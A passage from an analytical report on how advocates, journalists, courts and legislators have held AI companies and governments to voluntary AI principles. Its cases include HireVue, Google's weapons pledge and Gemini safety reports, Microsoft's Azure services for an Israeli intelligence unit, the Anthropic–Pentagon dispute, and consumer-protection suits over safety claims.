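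In its press release, HireVue (2021) said that it had "proactively" dropped facial analysis because software for analysing language had improved so much that faces no longer added useful information. Its chief data scientist told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4 percent even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. But HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged that public outcry was also part of the decision. The feature added some value for customers, he said in WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), "but it wasn't worth the concern".

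The two explanations are compatible, because a company needs less persuading to drop a nearly useless feature. In terms of the earlier worked illustration, the cost of giving way was close to zero. It may have been somewhat higher than the 0.25 percent figure suggests, because a feature can help sell software without making it more accurate. EPIC's senior counsel told WIRED he was surprised HireVue had dropped something so central to its marketing.

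A new Illinois law is another possible cause of the change. From January 2020 it required employers to tell applicants that AI would analyse their video interviews, explain how the software worked, and get their consent. Employers therefore had to describe facial analysis to the people most likely to dislike it, though the law did not ban the practice. HireVue said that it supported the law. Newspapers had also been attacking the software since October 2019. The complaint, the law and the bad press all came within six months of the change, so the timing does not show which of them caused it.

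Parker's remark is good evidence that criticism contributed, because it differs from the account in his company's press release. There is much less evidence that the OECD Principles contributed. Parker did not mention them, and EPIC's deception claim alone would probably have drawn similar attention.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

In the second case, Google had made the promise itself, three times. In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish a report on every major new model more powerful than existing ones. That October it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 group of countries. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about how it assessed risks and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

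Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the time its most capable model, without a safety report. The main events of 2025 were:

- **25 March:** Google released the model, calling it experimental.
- **3 April:** A Google executive said the company had not published a report because the release was experimental.
- **16 April:** Google published a model card with a brief section on safety tests.
- **28 April:** Google added 17 pages of test results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
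- **Late June:** Google published a longer technical report.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises.

Journalists were the first to invoke Google's promises. On 9 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the model's release with the commitments Google had signed. They also asked Google whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, and Google did not answer.

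PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, then organised the parliamentarians' letter. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before release, because the first report came three weeks late and did not mention outside testing. Google could answer this fairly easily, since the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results and Google said it had run the tests before release. PauseAI also says Google explicitly broke its promise to explain the role of governments. This accusation is stronger, because reporters had asked Google about it directly and Google had not answered.

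According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the governments and other outsiders who tested each model. The first demand would have closed the loophole for "experimental" releases. TIME noted that Google had offered the disputed release, supposedly a limited experiment, to all its free users within days.

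Nobody behind the letter could penalize Google. The 60 members of Parliament behind it were too few to pass a law, and the British government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could test only what companies chose to give it. Google's conduct also looked more normal because its rivals had been late or brief with their own reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same as Google's delay with its first model card.

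Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul. But it also gave TIME some of the information it had withheld in April. It said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, and that its other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The letter and the reporter's questions probably led Google to deliver a small part of what it had promised, five months late. Critics could now also object that the institute's testing began too late to inform the decision to release the model.

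The April and June reports came before the letter, so it cannot have prompted them. The press criticism may have sped up their release, although Google had already told reporters on 2 April that a report was coming.

Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, is a better test of whether the pressure lasted. Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks within days of releasing it in November 2025, much faster than before. But this single case is weak evidence that the letter worked, because the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply that August, and Google may have been preparing similar documents for regulators anyway.

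### Google's promise not to build weapons

In the third case, an employee protest led Google to publish AI principles. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends, and dozens resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles, which he described as "concrete standards".

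The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out the same day that this left the company a lot of discretion, because Google ruled out only weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people and did not say which international norms it meant.

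Employees were the third party enforcing the principles, and in 2018 they were hard to replace. The clearest sign that the new principles constrained Google came later that year, when it dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. Turner (2026) credits the principles for that decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit them, but also that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

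On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, refers to global competition, argues that democracies should lead in AI and sets out three new "tenets", but does not mention the removal. Under Zhu's method for coding safety frameworks, this would probably count as a silent revision, or at best a partly announced one. Reporters noticed within a day. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) linked the change to President Trump's return to office a few weeks earlier. Campaigners objected, but Google had written the promises alone and needed nobody's consent to delete them.

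Google signed a deal for classified military work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful uses and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

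| Date | Google's position on weapons | What critics could hold Google to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Will not build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | A ban with an unclear boundary |
| February 2025 | Will weigh benefits against risks and respect international law and human rights | A balancing test that Google applies itself |
| April 2026 | Accepts any lawful use by the Pentagon, with non-binding wording on autonomous weapons | Very little, since Google has no veto |

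Employees protested again, but this time they failed. About 600 signed an open letter before the deal, and the total later reached around 1,000. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would have let Google supply the military within limits. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner, who left in June, says they never gave him an assessment.

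Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why the staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace. After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Competitors had already accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon had just punished it by telling the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google's own staff had been the main threat to it in 2018, but by 2026 it could expect more trouble from the government for refusing.

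So many things changed at once that it is hard to tell how much the missing promise mattered. Staff had forced Google to act in 2018 without a written ban on weapons, so having one was clearly not essential. But in 2026 staff could no longer say that Google was breaking its own rule. They had to rely on older and more personal promises, such as a 2018 pledge by Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

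Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner replies that this cannot be true, since Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the prohibitions. Hassabis is partly right, since the 2018 text did contain that balancing test. But it applied the test to harmful technology in general and separately listed weapons as something Google would not build, whatever the benefits.

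OpenAI's experience suggests that a recent promise can still be awkward to break. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use and then signed its own Pentagon deal. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's had no such guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. OpenAI also faced a customer backlash that Google largely avoided.

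Pressure on Google continued through 2026. DeepMind staff in Britain voted in May to unionise over military contracts, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's technology, Fortune reported. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries, as she explained in Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google responded that its public-sector contracts comply with its AI Principles, according to 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of a BBC report. The principles no longer ban weapons, which makes compliance much easier to claim.

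### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. Unlike the promises in the other cases, these terms are part of a binding contract, but they bind the customer and do not oblige Microsoft to investigate customers or cut them off. Microsoft had also published human rights commitments, which no customer or court could easily enforce.

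Journalists and employees used nonbinding principles against Microsoft. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's Azure cloud service, demanded that the company end its contracts with the military. A group of shareholders filed a proposal for Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks detect misuse by customers.

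In May Microsoft (2025) said an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers, which weakens the finding.

Then, on 6 August, the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, published much more specific allegations. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing millions of phone calls by Palestinians on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had not opened the customer's files, but had found evidence in Microsoft's own records that supported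 parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

Microsoft could act because its terms allowed it to withdraw the services. Google gave up much of this power in its Pentagon contract. If journalists found that the Pentagon was using Google's AI in a lawful way that Google had said it opposed, Google could not respond as Microsoft did.

Campaigners and the company disagree about what caused the decision. No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that the decision came less than a month after a sit-in at Smith's office, according to The Verge. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft opened the review before the sit-in, which favours Smith's account of how it began. Employees had also protested before the May review, in which the company cleared itself.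 The new evidence in August is therefore a more plausible cause of the decision than protest alone.

The employees still mattered. Their campaign had already pushed Microsoft to publicly deny a breach, and the denial became embarrassing when better evidence appeared. Smith also addressed his announcement to the staff, many of whom he knew cared about the issue. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested over the protests by the time of the decision. Microsoft may also have had a legal motive, since storing intercepted calls in the Netherlands could have exposed it to complaints under European data-protection law.

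Microsoft withdrew only some services from one unit and kept its other business with the Israeli defence ministry, including security and military products, as Amnesty International noted. It is also doubtful that the surveillance stopped. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the country within days of the *Guardian*'s report, well before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to an extract of the reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Advocates therefore changed what Microsoft did, but it is unclear whether this protected the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

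### Restraint without a campaign

Companies sometimes hold back before any outsider has complained, and advocates deserve no credit in those cases. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although it was among the successful entrants. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Turner and based on internal records, the decision followed an ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources.

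If the ethics review was the real reason, it led Google to turn down weapons work a year after the company deleted its written promise not to do it. The people running the review may have mattered more than the written promise. Turner sees the episode as a sign that the review can stop some projects, but argues that it cannot work under the later Pentagon deal because Google will not know what the military is using its AI for.

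Anthropic lost military business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its contract already had limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it kept them despite outside pressure to remove them. It then challenged the government's decision in court. The net financial effect is uncertain, because Anthropic may have expected its stand to appeal to customers and staff. But the case is strong evidence against the view that AI companies keep their promises only when they lose nothing by it. Advocates did not use the promise to pressure Anthropic, because it did not need them to persuade it.

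### How the choice of cases biases the picture

These cases are well known partly because something newsworthy happened in them. When a company ignores a complaint, there is often nothing to report. EPIC's complaint about HireVue was one of many. The group also asked the FTC to investigate a secret system for rating young tennis players (EPIC, 2019), but that complaint rarely comes up in discussions of AI accountability.

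Press coverage can make advocates seem far more successful than they are if journalists favor successes. Suppose advocates invoke AI principles against companies 200 times, and the company changes its conduct in 10 of those cases, a success rate of 5 percent. If journalists cover 8 of the 10 successes and 12 of the 190 failures, the success rate among the 20 reported cases will be 40 percent.

Two of the four cases here are mostly failures, but both concern Google, which reporters follow closely. A small vendor that breaks its principles may never get attention from a journalist, let alone from 60 parliamentarians. Campaigners also choose convenient targets. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that his group was worried about other companies too, but focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

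A collection of prominent disputes could overstate how often complaints succeed, but also understate how often companies keep promises because they fear exposure. A company that keeps an expensive promise for this reason causes no scandal, and outsiders may never hear about it. The drone contest became public only because people inside the process spoke to reporters.

Advocates and companies describe these cases in ways that suit them. EPIC mentioned its complaint in its headline about HireVue's decision, while HireVue described the decision as independent. Advocates raise money and recruit members by claiming victories, and companies do not want to encourage more campaigns by admitting that one worked. Statements against the speaker's interest, like Parker's about the public outcry, are more informative.

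A fairer estimate would start with all complaints, whatever their outcome, as OECD Watch did for multinational companies. Researchers could do the same for AI by collecting every letter, regulatory complaint and shareholder proposal from a given year that cites an AI principle, then checking two years later what each company had done.

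## Case reports: governments and their own AI promises

Governments are in some ways harder to hold to AI principles than companies, because they can change the laws that restrain them and classify evidence that they broke a promise. But governments also answer to parliaments and courts, where advocates can challenge a broken promise. The cross-national studies of human rights treaties found better results where people could organise and press a claim. Individual cases show in more detail how this works with AI, and how much it depends on binding law.

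### Britain's register of algorithms

In 2020 an algorithm estimated grades for British pupils whose exams the pandemic had cancelled, and it favoured those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* uses the episode to explain why the UK needed its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government published in November 2021. The standard is a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, its purpose and how it affects decisions about citizens. Each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The government posts the records online.

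Public bodies could at first choose whether to take part, and few did. Pilots in 2022 led to six reports, covering central administrations, police forces and regulators, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. That year a House of Lords committee recommended making participation mandatory for algorithms used in policing and justice, but the government declined. Meanwhile, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, compiled its own register of automated tools in government, partly through freedom of information requests, and found dozens that were missing from the official register.

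Ministers announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records. In November the *Guardian* reported that the register held nine records after three years, and that no Whitehall department had added one since the announcement. The government published a new batch within weeks. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which can summon senior civil servants to explain themselves, complained that the total had reached only 33 by January.

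The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise and that the register held 125 records by spring 2026. So the register gained roughly 92 records in about fifteen months, compared with nine in its first three years.

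It is hard to say how much of the increase came from outside pressure. A new government took office in July 2024 and wanted public bodies to use much more AI, so it had its own reason to reassure people. Departments may also have been drafting records for months before the *Guardian* counted them. But the records arrived after journalists and a committee pointed out that they were missing, and after ministers set a date for the work, which suggests that calling the standard mandatory was not enough. The gap was easy to point out because anyone could count the records in the public register. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* describes one batch as a bid to demonstrate transparency, which suggests that the government expected scrutiny.

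Binding law played a smaller part. The requirement is government policy, so a department that ignores it breaks no statute. But freedom of information law helped the Public Law Project find tools that departments had not disclosed, which advocates used to show that the voluntary scheme was failing.

The promise the government kept was also narrower than it sounds. It left out the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments, although the wider requirement covers them. It applied only to tools that departments had identified themselves, so a tool that nobody reported would not count as missing. A published record does not make a tool fairer, though it may help someone challenge the tool later. The number of records does not show how often that happens.

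Australia's government has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Counting published statements can therefore be misleading, because an agency can meet the requirement without giving critics anything they can use.

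### Two judgments in Colombia

Courts can give a nonbinding text some force by using it to interpret binding law. Colombia has endorsed the OECD and UNESCO texts on AI, and its Constitutional Court has issued two judgments that bear on whether such endorsements matter.

In the case that led to Judgment T-323 of 2024, the mother of an autistic child argued that the family's health insurer should waive its fees for the child's therapy. A judge in Cartagena agreed with her in January 2023, and his ruling included answers he had obtained from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. One of his questions was whether an autistic child was exempt from such fees. The Constitutional Court had to decide whether his use of ChatGPT violated the right to due process, which includes the right to have a human judge decide the case.

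The court found no violation, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. But it warned that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning. It set out criteria for using AI in court, including transparency, privacy, human control and a duty to verify the output. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines within four months, and that body adopted them in December 2024.

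The court drew on the UNESCO Recommendation, among other international texts, for these criteria, which clearly resemble it. The Recommendation probably affected the content of the guidelines. It is much less likely to have affected the outcome of the case, which the court decided on the basis of Colombia's constitutional guarantee of due process. The order to write guidelines had force because a constitutional court issued it. Without that court, a judge who ignored the Recommendation would have faced no consequence.

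Judgment T-067 of 2025 concerned CoronApp, the Colombian government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Juan Carlos Upegui, a legal scholar, had asked for its source code, and the public agencies responsible refused. The court ruled in his favour and treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right of access to public information. That right comes from the constitution and a 2014 statute, which make disclosure the rule and require an agency to justify each exception. International AI texts such as the OECD Principles may make a judge more confident that this existing right covers source code, but a court could have ordered disclosure based on the right alone.

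In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully in using automatic facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a campaigner whose face the force had probably scanned, brought the case. The court based its ruling on privacy rights, data-protection law and a statutory duty to consider equality, and did not need AI principles. It also examined the force's own policies and found that they left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police needed clear rules to make their interference with privacy lawful, so the vagueness that normally protects whoever writes a nonbinding policy counted against them.

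An advocate who wants to use an AI principle in court therefore needs to find a closely related binding right. If one exists, the principle can help explain what that right means for a new technology. The two Colombian judgments are weak evidence that a principle can do more, even though Colombia is a favourable place to look. Its citizens can bring constitutional claims quickly and cheaply, and its Constitutional Court is used to giving instructions to the rest of the state.

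### Ranking governments on their endorsements

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American nonprofit, puts pressure on governments by ranking them. Marc Rotenberg founded it after leading EPIC, the group that complained about HireVue. The center's annual *AI and Democratic Values* index began in 2020 and scores countries on twelve questions, including whether they have endorsed the OECD AI Principles and, separately, whether they are carrying them out. It has the same two questions for the UNESCO Recommendation. Others cover matters such as public participation in AI policy and a legal right to algorithmic transparency. Each answer earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

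Separating endorsement from implementation is sensible because it shows the gap between them. But a government that endorsed both texts and then did nothing would still get two of the twelve points. The UNESCO question also barely distinguishes between countries, because nearly all of them adopted the Recommendation. The questions on implementation are more informative, but their answers depend more on judgement.

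There is no clear case of a government changing course because of its score. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a country that passes a law on algorithmic transparency rises in the index whether or not anyone in its government has read the index. Better evidence would be a minister citing the score in a debate, or a previously unplanned reform that addressed a specific criticism soon after publication.

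The American government can back its trafficking report by withholding aid, but a nonprofit has no power over the countries it ranks. Its index could still help local campaigners put pressure on their government, because they could take a low score to a legislator or a newspaper without having to collect the evidence themselves.

### The Pentagon's principles

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its use of AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The department followed up with a 2021 memo and an implementation plan, according to the Department of the Air Force.

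The principles do not forbid any use of AI. Personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the department decides what is appropriate. Its directive on autonomous weapons is more detailed, but also flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive requires human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon, and then let it select and engage targets by itself.

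In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, issued a new AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy left out the ethical principles. But the strategy did not expressly repeal the department's preference for human control. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The ethical principles are not in a statute, so the board's power, as written, covers rules based only on them.

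Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said in February that the principles were still very much in force. He argued that because the department is hierarchical, people follow a policy once the secretary has approved it. He is partly right, since a soldier or procurement officer can face discipline for ignoring an internal policy, and most AI principles lack even that means of enforcement. But the hierarchy gives nobody below the secretary a way to enforce the policy on him.

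### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance with the limits in place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

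The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions.

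Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed within days, under a law Congress had written with saboteurs and other hostile actors in mind.

The department used its ethical principles, which the public might have expected to restrain the military, to argue that Anthropic should give way. Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026) reported Michael's argument that the military already had safeguards and that these must override a company's own. He warned that an AI agent could stop working during an operation because of a limit its maker had built in.

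Michael also said that no company could set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). This argument is serious because many people who dislike the idea of an autonomous weapon would also dislike having a technology executive decide how their country fights. Its weakness is that "any lawful use" is a demanding standard only where the law is detailed, and Congress had passed very little. The Congressional Research Service found no legislation on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

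The principles were less useful to Anthropic. Its argument about unreliable models overlapped with the department's promise that its AI would be reliable. But the principles do not define how reliable a model must be for a given task, or who decides, so the company could not point to a clear breach. It based its refusal on its usage policy, which customers had accepted by contract, and on what it called its "deeply held values".

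### What the courts protected

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two procurement laws. The results so far conflict.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The bans announced on 27 February, and the designation under a defence procurement statute | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
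| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March 2026 | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the government, with one judge dissenting, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasons | Retaliation for speech, no fair process, and a breach of the statute | The secretary stayed within his authority under the Act and the Constitution |

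The April decision in Washington left one designation in place, but the California court's order still blocked the broader ban, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported at the time.

In August the California court found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government's argument that Anthropic might sabotage its models had largely failed, because the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

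The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. It found "ample support" for the other designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

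At least one outside filing, Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights & Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), cited soft law to the California court, in the form of the OECD's AI recommendation. But Anthropic won there on free speech, due process and the limits of procurement law. Those grounds would equally have protected a company that the government punished for criticising its farm policy.

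They also do not protect the two restrictions. The California court stressed that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Anthropic wins every appeal, the government will have to stop punishing it, but can still buy from competitors that accept any lawful use. So binding law may protect the company from retaliation without preventing the military uses the company objected to. To prevent those uses, Congress would have to legislate, for instance by writing the weapons directive into statute or refusing to fund particular uses.

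Other suppliers could see how much Anthropic's refusal might cost it. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Michael said in February that Anthropic was the only one of the department's four large AI contractors still refusing.

### Secrecy in defence and policing

In defence, even the company that supplies an AI model may never learn how the military uses it. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and it could not read military users' prompts to Claude or directly see what they did with it. Journalists and campaign groups know even less, because the department has not published the full range of its uses. Outsiders therefore have almost no chance of detecting a breach.

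A government can hold a supplier's questions against it, which gives other suppliers good reason not to ask. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic reportedly asked about the department's use of its model, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some operations. Michael's memo justifying the designation later listed, among the risks, that the company's leaders had questioned a military use of their technology. He traced this to a remark that one unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

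Police forces are usually less secretive than armies, but local forces in Britain don't have to list their tools in the register. Some forces joined the early pilots, but the later requirement covers central government and its associated bodies. The standard also includes steps to protect sensitive information, and officials are still working out how to balance openness against security threats such as cyberattacks. Some secrecy is justified, since a fraudster could learn from a detailed account of how a fraud detector works. But these limits are likely to make the register least informative about tools that can lead to an arrest or a lost benefit. Bridges could challenge facial recognition in Wales because the police had used it openly, whereas someone picked out for investigation by a secret system might never know there was anything to challenge.

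Legislators can partly make up for the missing publicity. Statutes that the US Congress passed in 2023 and 2024 require the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain the reasons. The department must also report to the committees each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These duties give the directive a protection that the 2020 principles lack. But the annual report covers weapons, so it would not have to mention a language model that analysed Americans' personal data.

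## Lawsuits that treat safety promises as deceptive statements

Consumer-protection law can apply when a company breaks a voluntary safety pledge while telling customers it is keeping it. A regulator then has to show only that the company described its testing falsely, not that it had a duty to run a safety test. The pledge becomes evidence of what the company led people to believe. In October and November 2026, ten American states sued OpenAI partly on this basis. None of the cases had reached a judgment by late November.

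### What a deception claim has to show

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains how it could apply to AI companies. To prove deception, the FTC has to establish three things:

1. The company made a representation, or left out something that customers needed to know. An advertisement, a blog post or a safety report can contain a representation.
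2. The statement or omission was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers did, such as whether they bought the product.

The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. If it advertises isolated test environments without ever checking that they are isolated, it risks liability even if nothing has escaped from them.

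State laws are broadly similar. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public.

Companies have two main defences. They can argue that the statement was puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on, or that it was an aspiration. A company that promises something and later changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement, because it may have meant the promise at the time. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who had sued after the chief executive violated the company's ethics code. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations, not a claim that everyone was following it. The case was brought under securities law, but an AI company could make the same argument about its principles.

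The invented statements below show how much the wording matters.

| Statement by an AI company | Likely defence | What a plaintiff would need |
|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Puffery | Probably nothing would be enough |
| "We will double our spending on safety research" | Aspiration | Evidence that the company never intended to, or kept repeating the claim after dropping the plan |
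| "Our test systems have no internet access" | That customers did not care | Records showing that the systems did have access |

Brinsa points out that a prompt telling an AI model it has no internet access is not advertising, but a similar claim in a sales presentation might be. Many safety frameworks also use undefined terms, such as "severe", that would be difficult to sue over.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so when EPIC complained about HireVue, it could only ask the agency to act. State attorneys general can sue under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs often can too, but they usually have to show that the deception harmed them.

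### *Kasky v. Nike*

The closest precedent for using a voluntary code in this way is a Californian case about working conditions. In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike's Asian suppliers of mistreating the people who made its shoes. Nike had voluntarily adopted a labour code for its suppliers. It defended its record in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying that its suppliers obeyed local wage laws and protected workers from abuse.

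Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike in 1998, arguing that these statements were false. His evidence included a leaked audit of a Vietnamese shoe factory that Nike itself had commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally, because California then allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public.

Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation and that the First Amendment protected its statements. Two lower courts agreed, but in 2002 the California Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. It classed the statements as commercial speech because a business had addressed them to likely customers and they made factual claims about its own operations. States can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading. The ruling left Nike free to argue that globalisation was good for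 poor countries.

By the same reasoning, an AI executive takes little legal risk by saying that AI will cure diseases, but a statement that the company constantly monitors its experiments is a factual claim about its operations. The legal position of pledges to governments is less clear, because companies make them primarily to officials, not customers. But companies usually publicise those pledges, which makes it easier to argue that they were also addressing customers.

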